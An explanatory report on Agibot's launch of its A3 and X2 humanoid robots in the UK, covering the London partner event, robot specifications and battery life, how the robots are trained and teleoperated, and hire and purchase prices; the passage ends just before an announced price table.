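# Agibot's launch of humanoid robots in the UK market

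## What did Agibot launch in London, and what did it claim?

Agibot is a Shanghai company that makes humanoid robots, four-legged robots, industrial robots and cleaning machines. At a conference for business partners in London on 30 June 2026, it showed its full-sized A3 humanoid in Europe for the first time and presented the smaller X2 to British business customers. It also named ten partners in the United Kingdom and Ireland and introduced a scheme for hiring robots by the day. Four days later, *In some jobs, they want to be replaced* (Richards, 2026), an article on the technology website TechRadar, reported claims from the event that humanoids could take over dangerous jobs and could one day teach children.

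Two former employees of the Chinese telecommunications group Huawei founded Agibot. A Reuters report in The Standard, *Chinese robot maker AgiBot plans Hong Kong IPO next year sources say* (2025), names them as Deng Taihua and Peng Zhihui. Agibot's store website dates the founding to February 2023. The company launched its A2 and X1 robots in August 2024 and GO-1, a general-purpose AI model for robots, in March 2025. Caixin's *AgiBot Begins Hong Kong IPO Process* (2026) reported on 24 July that Agibot had confirmed the start of a Hong Kong listing, the first formal disclosure of such plans among some 30 to 50 Chinese start-ups in its field. The London conference took place less than four weeks earlier, so Agibot's executives probably had investors as well as customers in mind when they described the future of the business.

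A humanoid robot has a head, a torso and two arms, and usually walks on two legs, though some makers also use the word for wheeled machines with a human-like upper body. Embodied AI is a wider term for AI that, unlike a chatbot, senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Agibot sorts its software into what it calls "three intelligences": locomotion (balance and whole-body movement), interaction (speech, vision and gesture) and manipulation (handling objects). A robot can be good at one of these and poor at another, so a buyer who watches it dance can judge its balance but learns very little about whether it can pack a box.

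It matters just as much whether a person is controlling the robot. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot from a distance, for example with a phone or a game controller. An autonomous robot chooses and carries out its actions without a person steering it. Onlookers often cannot tell which is happening, because a wave of the hand looks the same either way.

In Britain, Agibot sells to companies, universities and other organisations, not to households. William Shi, who runs its European and American markets, told the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon that Agibot sells only through partners, who build applications for the robots with its programming tools. La República's *China impulsa sus robots humanoides en el mundo para resolver varias tareas* (2026) reported the remark in November, and Shi's explanation that many industries want humanoids but Agibot cannot reach them all without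 applications. "Only" is slightly overstated, since the company's store site lets visitors buy some products online and request quotes for others. Agibot's reliance on partners still explains why it chose a partner conference for its British debut. Robot-as-a-Service (RaaS) fits the same plan, because the customer hires the robot by the day or longer and a local firm delivers and supports it.

### The event on the Greenwich Peninsula

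More than 300 professionals attended the conference on the Greenwich Peninsula in south-east London. That figure comes from *Agibot expands to include 10 UK, Ireland partners* (2026), a report by the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star. The day included robot demonstrations, talks and expert panels. Agibot had already held partner conferences in the same series in Shanghai and Hong Kong.

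TechRadar's *Robots should understand you, talk to you, and work for you* (2026), an independent account by the same reporter as the article on jobs and children, describes several A3 and X2 humanoids at demonstration stations around the room. People controlled all of them with smartphones and PlayStation controllers. One X2 danced to music in front of a constant crowd. Another, wearing the football shirt of the England striker Harry Kane, kicked a ball into a net. A third wore armour modelled on the Japanese giant-robot series Gundam, to show how far a customer could change its appearance. The A3 greeted guests and posed for photographs, and Agibot also presented it on stage as its flagship. An X2 took part in a mock interview on stage, and the reporter concluded that it had nothing of its own to say yet.

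Agibot also brought robots that weren't part of the humanoid launch. Its D1 quadrupeds, which are dog-like four-legged robots, did backflips on command, and one waved a front leg. The G2, a wheeled industrial robot, and the C5, a cleaning robot, were also there. These two are the closest to doing ordinary paid work, but TechRadar's reporter mentions no task that either performed at the event. Nearly everything in the report concerns locomotion and interaction, and the reporter doesn't establish whether an Agibot humanoid can handle tools, parts or parcels.

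The company's own release, AGIBOT (2026), lists three highlights: the European debut of the A3, a new scheme for hiring humanoids from £1,999 a day, and continued work with local partners. It omits the dancing, the football, the armour and the hand-held controllers. The company recommends the A3 for education, entertainment, exhibitions, customer engagement and guided services. Most of these involve working in front of an audience, as the humanoids did when the reporter saw them.

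TechRadar describes the launch as the arrival of a range of humanoids in the British business market, whereas Agibot presents only the A3 as new, and new only to Europe. AAP's *AGIBOT Unveils New Generation of Embodied AI Robots and Models* records that the company had already announced its latest generation of machines, along with eight AI products to run on them. Agibot had also exhibited in London five months before the June event. In a release of 23 January 2026, AGIBOT (2026) described its first appearance at BETT, a large education technology exhibition in the city, where it said it had shown its full product portfolio. Besides the A3, the June event added a way for British organisations to get one of the robots.

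### The partners and their roles

Agibot announced ten partners for the United Kingdom and Ireland. The Star names three of them: Scancom, Smart City Consultancy and LEC Robotics. Together, the ten cover retail distribution, showcases for possible uses, after-sales service, and research and development.

Shyen Kotecha, head of robotics and connectivity at Scancom, said that Scancom would be Agibot's master distributor in the United Kingdom, the company that imports its products and supplies other sellers. In Agibot's release, Kotecha says Scancom brings sales channels, access to customers, logistics and service support. He told the conference that he would start with education and research and with robots in logistics, distribution and sorting. He also predicted that British demand would grow enormously over the next five years. As a distributor, Scancom has an interest in such a forecast,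 and Kotecha is not on record with a figure to support it.

Smart City Consultancy operates a retail venue called Smart City in Milton Keynes, north-west of London. Agibot has its own area there, where it displays the A3, the X2, the older A2 humanoid and the D1 quadruped. Agibot calls this a "retail deployment" and says it is exploring how robots can attract customers, receive and guide them, and promote brands. On that description, the site is closer to a showroom than to a shop where robots do staff jobs such as stocking shelves, though drawing people in may well be worth money to a shopping centre.

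The role of LEC Robotics is less clear, because The Star does not match it to any one of the four lines of business. The same report describes Extend Robotics as working with Agibot but does not identify it as one of the ten. Jaynesh Vanmali, Extend's principal robotics engineer, praised Agibot's sensors and actuators (the motors that move the joints) and said that Extend trains the robots for clients' tasks that traditional automation cannot do. He also said that, with hardware maturing quickly, his company concentrates on software for more dexterous work. Buyers should probably not expect much dexterity on delivery if a partner's business is teaching the robot to use its hands.

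### What the speakers said

Daniel Jiang is the most senior Agibot speaker in the accounts of the day. "The robot business is the AI business," he said in his London presentation, and he described robots that understand people, talk to them and work for them. TechRadar calls him co-founder and chief operating officer. In the programme for its Shanghai conference in April, AGIBOT (2026) lists him as partner, co-president and head of marketing, sales and service, and uses "founder" and "co-founder" only for its chief executive, Edward Deng, and its technology chief, Zhihui Peng. Jiang also said Agibot expected partners in the European market to bring in 8% of its revenue in 2026.

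To support its slogan about AI, Agibot said that the three intelligences take up 75% of its research and development staff and 80% of its research and development budget. The figures measure effort rather than progress, and the same reporter describes autonomous operation as a stated goal that Agibot has yet to reach.

Yan Xiong, the president of research and development, said mass production was "the first hurdle" for the industry and the next step was to make the whole portfolio commercially available. He added that AI had to move from screens into the physical world. Agibot had by then announced its 15,000th robot, so Xiong was in effect placing the company at the start of the second stage, with the London conference as part of it. His sequence does not include establishing that the robots do a given job well enough to be worth the price, and a company can mass-produce robots and offer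 them for sale before anybody has done that.

Shi, the executive for Europe and America, said Agibot chose the United Kingdom because it was a strategically important market with strong innovation, mature partners and varied places to use robots, and because the company wanted a starting point for wider deployment in Europe. Agibot was already building partnerships in Italy, Germany and Spain.

Outside speakers on a panel discussed how robots move from research into everyday use. They included John Kourentis, who develops the robotics market for the British chip designer Arm, and representatives of Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, the AI chip maker NVIDIA and the Oxford Robotics Institute, a university research group. In *AGIBOT shows how physical AI is moving to real-world deployments*, Kourentis argues that capability is no longer the only obstacle. A humanoid has to process sensor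 data, run its AI models and coordinate its joints all at once, within tight limits on battery, heat and weight. A larger AI model is no improvement if it drains the battery or responds too late. He concludes that developers need one common computing platform, from training in the cloud to the chips inside the robot. That conclusion suits his employer, since Arm supplies such a platform to Agibot, but the engineering constraints are real regardless.

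Yang Wang, an analyst at the market-research firm Counterpoint Research, attended the event and came away with a similar impression. In *AGIBOT UK APC2026* (2026), published the next day, he wrote that much of the discussion concerned installations, productivity, service models and practical uses, and that universities and research institutions were surprisingly well represented. He compared humanoids with smartphones, where outside developers did much to decide which systems won. He suggested that the industry was moving from whether the robots work to the harder question of how to deploy them widely, but wrote that serious technical, economic and regulatory problems remain.

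The demonstrations cast doubt on the first half of that judgement. People talked about installations and productivity in the same room as humanoids that needed a person with a game controller. Agibot does have robots in industrial use, including G2 machines at a Chinese factory of the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. But the G2 is a wheeled industrial model, and its record on a Chinese production line does not show that an A3 or an X2 would perform as well in Britain. People around this event used "deployment" for both the factory work in China and the display in Milton Keynes.

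### The two claims about jobs and children

The boldest claims connected with the launch come from the 4 July article. According to its headline, Agibot said humanoids "could take over 'dangerous' jobs" and could "one day even teach children". The summary cites an executive who spoke at the launch about the company's vision of the future of work. Neither the headline nor the summary gives the executive's name, so attributing the remarks to Jiang, Xiong or Shi would be a guess.

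Both claims are cautiously worded. They use "could", so they describe possibilities rather than promise what a product will do. The claim about dangerous work has no date. The claim about children says only "one day", so it cannot refer to the A3 or X2 as Agibot offered them in June. The headline puts quotation marks around the word "dangerous" and the opening phrase, "In some jobs, they want to be replaced", which are presumably the executive's own words. The part about teaching children is not in quotation marks and may be a paraphrase.

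In that opening phrase, "they" most naturally means the people who now do the jobs, so the executive was probably saying that some workers would welcome a robot in their place. Even if a robot can do a dangerous task, whether the worker wants to give it up depends on what happens to their wages afterwards. A second, shorter summary of the article refers to plans to "mechanize manufacturing", which suggests that the executive was thinking at least partly of factories.

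Agibot's release on the conference contains neither claim. It mentions logistics, facility operations and industrial customers, but not removing people from danger. Another Agibot executive had made a related case for factory robots earlier in the year. In Yicai Global's *Robots Free Chinese Workers From Dirty, Dangerous, and Dull Factory Jobs*, Yao Maoqing, who heads the company's embodied intelligence unit, said that robots make strenuous and repetitive work more consistent, and that their output doesn't vary with mood because they have none. That headline also mentions danger, but Yao's quoted argument is about quality.

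Agibot mentions education far more often in its material, but seldom means a robot teaching a class. In its June release, the company offers robots for hire so that schools and universities can test and develop uses for them, and at BETT in January it promoted its products for teaching and research in embodied AI. In both cases the robot is equipment that people learn about or learn with. A humanoid that teaches children would have to explain, listen, notice confusion and keep order, and the reporter in Greenwich saw no robot do any of these things without a person at the controls.

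## How do the A3 and X2 work, and who controls them?

The A3 and X2 are controlled partly by a person with a game controller and partly by software on the robot. The person pushes a stick to make the robot walk, or picks a dance from a list. The software then adjusts about thirty joints many times a second to carry out the command without the robot falling over. Whether the robot could work without an operator depends on its AI models and on hardware such as its cameras, computer and hands.

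### The two bodies

The A3 is as tall as an adult, and the X2 is about as tall as an eight-year-old. The A3 figures below come from AGIBOT's user manual for the robot (2026) and its product page, *A3*. The X2 figures come from AGIBOT's product page for that robot and its developer page, *1.2 Robot Specifications*. Agibot sells several versions of the X2. TechRadar gives the London X2's weight as 39 kg, which matches the better-equipped X2 Ultra, not the basic model.

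| | A3 | X2 Ultra | Basic X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 173 cm | 131 cm | 131 cm |
| Weight | 55 kg | about 39 kg | about 35 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 31 | 30 (31 in the newer version) | 25 |
| Payload | 5 kg per arm | 3 kg in certain postures, 1 kg across the full range | 3 kg in certain postures, 1 kg across the full range |
| Battery | 1,152 Wh | about 421 or 500 Wh (Agibot gives both) | about 500 Wh |
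| Stated running time | up to 10 hours | about 2 hours of slow walking | about 2 hours of slow walking |
| Battery swap | 10 seconds | yes, no time given | yes, no time given |
| Cameras and distance sensors | stereo colour camera | LiDAR, depth camera, several colour cameras | one colour camera |
| Computer | two RK3588 boards | two RK3588-type boards and an NVIDIA Orin NX | two RK3588 boards |

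A degree of freedom is one independent joint movement, such as bending an elbow. The A3 has 31, not counting its hands: seven in each arm, six in each leg, three in the waist and two in the neck. The hands are silicone, and the robot comes with a pair of silicone fists that the owner can fit with a screwdriver. RBTX, an online marketplace for robots, lists a later model, the A3 Ultra, with 51 degrees of freedom, including ten in each hand, which leaves the same 31 for the rest of the body. The standard A3's hands therefore appear to have no motorised joints, and its payload of 5 kg per arm describes what the arm can hold up, not what the fingers can grip. Agibot makes a gripper and a jointed hand for the X2, but customers buy them separately and they fit only the higher versions.

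Although the A3 is the flagship, it is less well equipped to find its way around than the X2 Ultra. The X2 Ultra has LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a depth camera, which records how far away each point in a picture is. The A3 has neither. According to AGIBOT's manual, the A3's stereo camera is for recognising and responding to people. The A3 does have satellite positioning and ultra-wideband radio, a short-range system that locates it to within 10 cm, so that more than a hundred A3s can keep formation on a stage. These systems give the robot's own location but don't detect obstacles in its path.

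The computers differ in the same way. The RK3588 is a low-power processor, adequate for running joints, a screen and a camera. The X2 Ultra adds an NVIDIA board rated at 157 trillion operations a second, which makes it better suited to running AI models on the robot itself. In the manual, the "advanced computing board" entry for the A3 is blank.

Neither robot is built for rough ground. Agibot tells A3 owners to use the robot only on flat, dry and stable surfaces. According to its datasheet, the X2 can cross steps of up to 5 cm, far lower than an ordinary stair, and handle slopes of up to 10 degrees (AGIBOT, 2025).

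### What ten hours of battery life means

AGIBOT's store page lists the A3's "dual battery capacity" as 1,152 watt-hours, so the figure covers both batteries. The product page also uses watt-hours, but TechRadar gives the figure as "1152W", and watts measure the rate of energy use rather than capacity. Over ten hours, the batteries could supply an average of about 115 watts, roughly what two incandescent light bulbs use.

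Agibot also advertises a power-to-weight ratio of 0.218 kW per kilogram. For a 55 kg robot, that is 12 kW, which matches the peak power Agibot states. Running at 12 kW would drain the batteries in just under six minutes, but the joints can only need that much power for an instant, for example at the take-off of a somersault. One second at peak power uses as much energy as 104 seconds at the average power over a ten-hour run.

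Agibot explains in a note to the ten-hour figure that the robot spent equal time standing and walking, and that speed and load affect the result. Elsewhere in the same manual, it divides the ten hours into six of standing and more than four of walking. The two versions differ slightly, and neither includes dancing.

Given the X2's power consumption, even five hours of walking and five of standing looks ambitious for the A3. Agibot's datasheet puts the smaller X2's typical consumption at about 240 watts. At that rate, five hours of walking would take 1,200 Wh, more than the A3's batteries hold, leaving nothing for standing. The newer developers' figures for the X2 are lower, at 421 Wh for two hours of walking at half a metre per second, or about 210 watts. On that basis, the A3 would have 102 Wh left for five hours of standing, or about 20 watts to run two computers, a screen, the radios and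 every motor that holds the body upright.

The A3 must therefore walk on much less power than the X2, although it is 16 kg heavier. This is possible because longer legs and better motors can both save energy. According to heise's *Agibot*, a report from the CES technology fair in Las Vegas in January 2026, the older A2 lasts three hours standing and one and a half walking, so walking uses twice as much power. If the same ratio roughly holds for the A3, it would use about 77 watts standing and 154 walking. These figures assume light activity, such as reception work with occasional walking. If a stage routine averaged 500 watts, a number chosen only for illustration, the A3 would last about two hours and twenty minutes.

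Agibot warns that an A3 with a nearly flat battery may topple suddenly, and tells owners to recharge or replace the battery as soon as only one of the four indicator lights is still on, which happens below 25%. An operator who follows this advice would get seven and a half hours instead of the full ten, at the same average power use. The quick battery swap makes up for much of this. The owner can take out one battery while the robot stands switched on, and although it won't walk until both are back in place, that is a small inconvenience for a robot that has breaks between numbers.

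### Locomotion: how a robot learns a dance

Engineers usually base a robot's dance on a human dancer's movements, though TechRadar's reporter doesn't describe how Agibot produced the X2's London dance. They record the dancer with motion-capture cameras, or use software that estimates the position of each joint from ordinary video. They then adapt the movement to the robot, whose limbs have different lengths and limits. For instance, the A3's waist tilts only 20 degrees to either side, so engineers would have to make a deep sideways bend shallower.

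The robot would fall over if it simply played these joint angles back. Its weight is distributed differently from the dancer's, and a small slip of one foot changes what every other joint should do next. So engineers train a neural network in a physics simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The network controls a simulated robot, gaining points for staying close to the dancer's pose and losing them for falls, jerky movements and overloaded joints. The simulated robot falls constantly at first, but training strengthens whatever scored well. After a very large number of attempts, the network can perform the dance and recover from small errors.

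No simulator matches a real floor and real motors exactly, so a network trained in only one simulated world may fail on a real robot. Engineers therefore vary the simulated physics. In *WholeBodyVLA*, a project by Agibot, Fudan University and the University of Hong Kong, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) published the ranges they used to train a leg controller for the X2. The controller is for walking, turning and squatting, not dancing, but the move from simulator to robot poses the same problem. They varied the grip of the floor from almost icy to very sticky and the mass of each body part by up to 20%. They also added up to 10 kg to the torso, delayed the sensor readings and commands, and pushed the robot every four seconds. A network that works under all these conditions is more likely to work on a real exhibition floor.

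The finished controller runs 50 times a second on a small computer inside the robot. It receives the joint positions, the body's rotation, the direction of gravity and the command, but no camera images. A humanoid can therefore keep its balance through a complicated routine without any information about the room, so graceful dancing isn't evidence that it can see the audience.

A robot can balance well and still end up in the wrong place. In a simulated test, Jiang and colleagues commanded the X2 to step sideways at 0.3 metres per second for five seconds, which should have moved it 1.5 metres. It stopped 55 cm from the correct spot on average. For walking forwards and backwards, the error was 21 cm. An audience would hardly notice either error, but both would make a robot miss when putting a bag into a box.

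Agibot wants to make it quicker to teach its robots new movements. Its April release on new robots and AI models describes a Behavioral Foundation Model that copies a human movement from a single demonstration or a short video. It also describes a Generative Control Foundation Model that turns text, sound or video into movement as the input arrives. If both work as described, customers could add new routines without a separate round of training for each one. Agibot gives no failure rates for either model. Customers can also create movements in LinkCraft, a tool that requires no programming.

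To start a dance on the A3, the operator opens the list of skills in a phone app, chooses the dance, confirms a safety message and slides a button. The robot then follows fixed choreography, correcting its balance as it moves. It makes the same gestures whether or not anyone is watching.

### Interaction: from a question to an answer and a gesture

The A3 picks up speech through eight microphones at the front and back of its body. It also comes with a clip-on microphone, which is presumably useful in a noisy hall. Visitors can choose one of the robot's stored actions by voice, and the manual gives "Please shake hands" as an example command.

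Open conversation requires a much larger model. In April Agibot announced WITA Omni, which it said combines sight, sound, language and movement in one system. *XBot-Omni* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest technical account of such a system. It describes a model from Agibot's X-Lab research group and demonstrates it on the X2. The paper came out in November, more than four months after the London conference, so guests there did not encounter the model, but it shows how the parts of such a system fit together.

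XBot-Omni has three components, called the Thinker, the Talker and the Actor. The Thinker receives the sound, the camera video and the conversation so far, and composes a reply. Each piece of video is marked with a time in seconds. The Talker turns the reply into speech a little at a time, so it can start before the whole sentence is ready. The Actor produces gestures and facial expressions.

Earlier systems mostly waited for finished speech and then generated arm movements to match the sound. But the audio can lack information a gesture needs, such as the apple's position when the reply is "the apple is right there". The Actor therefore takes its information from inside the other two components. The Thinker identifies which object the reply refers to, and further software estimates its position in three dimensions. One part of the Actor then requests a pointing gesture, while another tracks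 the speech and starts the arm early enough for the gesture to coincide with the right words. Another program then converts the movement into joint angles for the X2. The whole system takes a median of 527 milliseconds to make its first movement.

Gu and colleagues tested the gestures without a human audience, using 119 short replies that were each meant to convey one idea, such as "left", "large" or "goodbye". Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash watched silent videos of the movements on a standard simulated body and described them, and the researchers scored each description against the intended meaning. A score of 1 meant an ambiguous gesture, 2 a clear but incomplete one and 3 a clear and complete one. XBot-Omni averaged 1.38, more than twice the 0.61 of the best earlier system but still between ambiguous and clear. In 54 of the replies, the gesture was clear enough for its timing to count, and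 in 46 of those it coincided with the right words.

Pointing worked much better if the system already had the target's coordinates. On 100 selected clips, special training raised its accuracy score from 0.36 to 0.99, almost the same as the human reference. Finding the coordinates is harder. In a separate test, the model located about two-thirds of the targets in a scene to within 20 cm. The researchers did not measure how often a robot that sees an apple ends up pointing at it, but locating the apple is probably the weaker step.

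The model is also uneven at interpreting visual and audio input. It answered 86.3% of questions correctly on Daily-Omni, a test about everyday videos with sound, slightly ahead of leading general models from Alibaba and Google. On another test's questions about safety boundaries, it scored 68.8%, again ahead of both rivals but still wrong on nearly a third of the questions. Such errors matter much more in a robot than in a chatbot because a robot can act physically.

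It is only partly clear where this computing happens. TechRadar reports that the three intelligences run on AI models in the robot that communicate with cloud servers, but it doesn't list which tasks run where. Balance has to be controlled on board, because otherwise the robot would fall if it lost its connection. Conversation seems to depend heavily on the network. heise reported that visitors at CES couldn't interact with Agibot's robots because there was no fast internet connection. The A3's modest computer is also unlikely to run a large language model. Owners set the robot's personality, voice, knowledge and language on LinkSoul, an online platform with separate sites for Asia, Europe and America. Voice commands don't work until the owner has chosen a language there. When a visitor talks to an A3, the robot therefore probably sends their speech to servers outside the building.

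Hirers therefore need to check the venue's mobile signal as well as its floor. The A3 has two 5G modules and takes two SIM cards, so Agibot has evidently considered the signal problem. An exhibition hall with thousands of phones is still a difficult place for a robot that needs the network to hold a conversation.

### Manipulation: how people teach robots to handle things

Robot makers have to produce their own training data, because nobody had a stock of recorded joint movements for tasks like folding a T-shirt that was comparable to the existing text chatbots learned from. *Can AI-Trained Humanoid Robots Solve China's Labor Crisis* (Allwork.Space, 2025), by Reuters reporters, describes Agibot's method. The city authorities provided a warehouse in a Shanghai suburb rent-free, where 200 people operated about 100 robots. The site ran for 17 hours a day, and the operators repeatedly made the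 robots fold T-shirts, make sandwiches and open doors.

Teleoperation here is used to teach the robot. While a person steers it through a task, the system stores the camera images and joint movements at each moment. A vision-language-action model then trains on these recordings. Given a camera image and an instruction, such as to put the bag in the carton, it predicts the movement the operator made next. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual movements. The trained model can then control a robot without a human operator. It takes an image, predicts a short movement, sends it to the joints and repeats the process with a new image, so it can adjust if the bag slips. The recordings help it much less when the scene looks unlike anything in them.

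Such recordings are expensive, and few show a humanoid walking and handling things at once. Jiang and colleagues reduced the need for them by using about 300 hours of video from a head-mounted camera, worn by an operator who walked up to objects, turned and squatted. For arm movements they used AgiBot World, Agibot's large collection of real robot recordings. The videos contain no joint angles, so the researchers first trained a program to compress the change between two frames into a code for the kind of movement that caused it. The main model then learned to predict these codes from a picture and an instruction. It needed teleoperation only at the end of training, when operators recorded 50 demonstrations of each of three tasks, using a virtual-reality headset to control the arms and a joystick to control the legs. About ten times a second, the finished model produces arm positions and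 a simple command that the leg controller carries out.

The three tasks resemble work a warehouse might want done. In the first, the robot picks up a paper bag with both hands, steps sideways to a carton, squats and puts the bag inside. In the second, it squats to lift a box, stands, turns and places the box on a cart. In the third, it takes the handle of a 50 kg cart and pushes it several metres in a straight line. The robot attempted each task 25 times, and two judges who did not know which system was running decided whether each step had succeeded.

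| Task | First step completed | Whole task completed | Whole task with a conventional leg controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 23 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Loading a box | 19 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Pushing a cart | 23 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

The researchers report an average score of 78%, against 56.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, the better of two existing models that they adapted to the robot. The score is averaged over individual steps, so a robot that picks up the bag but misses the carton gets half the credit. An employer would count finished jobs, and the robot finished 52 out of 75, or 69%. Bag packing succeeded in about half of only 25 attempts, so the true rate for that task could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 70%.

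The last column is the most instructive. With the conventional leg controller, the robot still grasped the bag 22 times out of 25, but it delivered only one. It failed mainly because it stumbled, drifted off course or turned when it should have gone straight, which left its hands in the wrong place. Agibot's wheeled G2 largely avoids this problem, which helps explain why the company's factory work so far relies on that model rather than on its legged humanoids.

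In further tests that varied the robot's starting position, models trained with at least half of the human video needed only 25 teleoperated examples to match what the others achieved with 200. If that holds for other tasks, an afternoon of recording could be enough to teach a robot a new job. The researchers say that long sequences and delicate handwork remain difficult.

The robot in these tests was an X2 prototype with grippers and an extra camera on its head. The main model ran on a separate workstation with a powerful desktop graphics card, and only the leg controller ran on the robot. A customer who hires an X2 for a day does not get the workstation or the training. The experiment shows that an X2 body can do more in a laboratory with the right equipment than anyone saw it do at the London conference.

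Agibot has newer models for handling objects. In its April release, the company describes GO-2 as a model that plans a chain of actions before carrying them out, and says it leads on major benchmarks but gives no scores. Another product, SOP, is supposed to let robots at customers' sites keep learning from their daily work. MEgo uses a hand-held gripper and a camera to record people, so collecting training examples does not require a robot. These products may well make Agibot's robots more capable, but a standard A3 could make little use of them without different hands.

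### Who was in control in London?

People used phones and game controllers to operate the robots at the London event, so the demonstrations weren't autonomous. It's unclear how much the operators were doing, because they could use the same phone to start a three-minute dance with one swipe or to direct every step.

A teleoperated robot relies on a person to see and make decisions from moment to moment, while an autonomous one relies on its own sensors. A robot can also replay a routine, in which a person or a timer starts a movement that engineers prepared in advance. All three modes may use the same balance software, which makes them hard to tell apart.

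The X2's dance was almost certainly a replayed routine, because a person with a hand-held controller could not steer thirty joints in time to music. In the football demonstration, an operator probably walked the robot up to the ball and then pressed a button for a prepared kick. The A3 that greeted guests could have been steered or replaying a routine. Its manual describes both methods, with a hand-held controller for walking and the app for handshakes and dances. Moving the ball at the last moment would be an easy way to check how the football robot is controlled. A prepared kick would miss, a steered robot would follow the ball only if the operator noticed the move, and an autonomous robot would adjust without anyone touching the controls.

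Steering a robot at a trade show is not dishonest, and it is sensible with a crowd close by. The problem for buyers is that Agibot advertises the X2 differently. On its product page, the company promises autonomous navigation, obstacle avoidance and automatic charging, with "fully intelligent operation without the need for remote control". According to a note further down the page, the basic X2 does not support these functions, and customers for the X2 Ultra should ask the sales team about customisation. Automatic charging also needs a special charging station, and the listed box contents include a remote controller.

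Agibot is more careful about the A3, warning on its store page that the abilities in its demonstrations "are not enabled by default" and may need further programming, added AI models and testing at the customer's site. The company sells a standard version with a package of entertainment skills and a developer version that customers can program, both with the same hardware. A hirer can use an A3 more or less as it comes to greet visitors and dance, but would need a developer, and very likely additional sensors, to have it guide visitors round a museum by itself.

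Agibot seems to have noticed the gap. On 20 July, three weeks after the London conference, AGIBOT (2026) announced the A3 Ultra at a large AI conference in Shanghai. It has LiDAR, depth cameras and a much more powerful NVIDIA computer, and it can recharge itself. The battery capacity is the same, but the stated running time falls from ten hours to eight, which implies that the average draw rises from 115 to 144 watts. Some increase was to be expected, because the newer robot is 5 kg heavier and has far more electronics to power.

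In November the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published a short video of this model. According to *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly* (2026), the A3 Ultra climbs stairs, squeezes sideways through narrow gaps and gets over obstacles, navigating autonomously and adjusting its movements as it goes. The accounts of the London event describe nothing close to this. However, the video shows only selected moments and gives no count of failed attempts. Agibot had also not yet announced the A3 Ultra when it addressed its British partners. Someone who sees the footage and then hires an A3 could easily confuse the two models.

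Agibot showed both human-controlled and autonomous robots in the same hall at its display in Shanghai in July. The company described its boxing robot as teleoperated, copying a person's movements with little delay. Its table-tennis robot used cameras to predict the path of the ball and moved to meet it. The table tennis is much better evidence of autonomy because no operator was choosing the strokes, though the boxing probably looks more impressive to most visitors. Agibot also said that more than 30 of its robots were guiding visitors and answering questions around the conference venues, but it did not report how often staff had to step in.

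A person is normally in charge of a robot, even one that can act alone. According to the X2's datasheet, its remote controller overrides the app, and the app overrides voice commands. A staff member with the controller can therefore override a visitor's instructions. The controller supplied with the A3 lasts about four hours on a charge.

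## What do the robots cost, and why sell them in Britain?

A British customer can hire an Agibot humanoid from £1,999 a day, about twenty times what a minimum-wage worker earns in an eight-hour shift. Ten days of hire cost roughly as much as buying the cheapest X2. The hire price makes no sense for a company that needs another worker, but it may be reasonable for one that wants to draw a crowd to its trade-fair stand, and Agibot's plan for Europe starts with that kind of customer.

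### What a day's hire buys

In its June release, AGIBOT says prices start at £1,999 a day for a humanoid and £899 for a quadruped, with "localized deployment and operational support". The company doesn't specify which humanoid is available for £1,999, but as a starting price it probably applies to the small X2, and an A3 may well cost more. The release also omits how many hours count as a day and whether VAT and transport are extra.

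A customer should ask what "operational support" includes. It could mean an operator who steers the robot all day or a technician who comes if something breaks. People were controlling all the humanoids at the London event, so a customer who gets only a technician may also have to find an operator.

Agibot had launched a wider hire scheme in March 2026 at Mobile World Congress, a technology fair in Barcelona. Gizmochina's *AGIBOT unveils full humanoid robot lineup and rental service at MWC 2026* (2026) gives a starting price of €899, a minimum hire of one day and availability in 17 countries and regions. Customers describe their event on a form and Agibot suggests suitable robots, according to BGR's *Agibot Launches Humanoid Robot Rental Program (And The Price Might Surprise You)* (2026). Installation can follow within two working days, and Agibot provides technical staff on site.

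Neither outlet says which robot the €899 price is for. BGR's headline is about humanoids, but the later British prices suggest it is for a robot dog, which is listed at £899. If so, British customers pay about 15% more for the dog than customers in the euro area, assuming €1.15 to the pound. It would also mean that €899 and £1,999 are prices for different machines, and that the price of hiring a humanoid did not double between March and June.

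Hiring a robot is far cheaper in China. Agibot launched a hire platform there called Qingtian Zu in December 2025. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai launches nation's first open robot leasing platform* (2025) lists its prices by what the robot can do. A basic humanoid that waves, walks and shakes hands costs about 3,000 yuan a day (about £320 at $1.33 to the pound). A version that also dances, salutes and shoots a ball costs about 5,000 yuan (£540), and a robot dog costs 1,500 yuan. The X2 that danced in London did roughly what the 5,000-yuan version does, so a British customer would pay nearly four times the Shanghai price for a similar show.

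Chinese prices also vary widely. TMTPost's *Chinese Robotics Startup AgiBot Launches Robot Rental Platform* (2025) reports about 500 yuan a day for a D1 Ultra quadruped and up to 100,000 yuan for the most expensive hires. The platform supplies operators, programming, transport and repairs as well as robots, though the Shanghai government's article doesn't specify which of these the daily price covers. The British premium probably goes partly to staff and transport in a country with few of the robots, and partly to the distributor's margin.

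### What it costs to buy one

Agibot publishes a price for only one of the two humanoids. Its online store lists the X2 Neo, a version for performances, at $25,600 before shipping, taxes and import charges. The Neo comes with a hand-held controller but has no LiDAR or depth camera, and customers cannot write their own software for it. Agibot directs buyers who want autonomous navigation to the X2 Ultra.

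Resellers charge more. The American dealer Maverick Drone lists Agibot's X2 at $29,999 and the X2 Ultra at $49,999. In Germany, Unchained Robotics' *AGIBOT X2 Basic* lists the simplest version at €30,300 before VAT, or from €1,000 a month. The German listing includes autonomous navigation as a feature, but according to Agibot's own product page, the basic X2 doesn't have it. A British buyer who sees a similar listing should get the feature confirmed in writing.

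AGIBOT asks customers to contact its sales team about the A3, and prices listed elsewhere vary widely. The robot directory Humanoid.Guide lists the A3 at $45,000. American Satellite's *Agibot A3 Dual-Battery Interactive Service Humanoid Robot + Free Shipping* lists it for advance order at $69,995, and Robots Asia's *Agibot A3 Series* lists it at about $110,000. The highest price may be for a different configuration, because Robots Asia also lists a battery life of eight hours, which is AGIBOT's figure for the newer A3 Ultra.

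The table converts these prices into pounds at the same assumed exchange rates and compares them with hire at £1,999 a day. The purchase prices exclude delivery and import charges unless the seller includes them.

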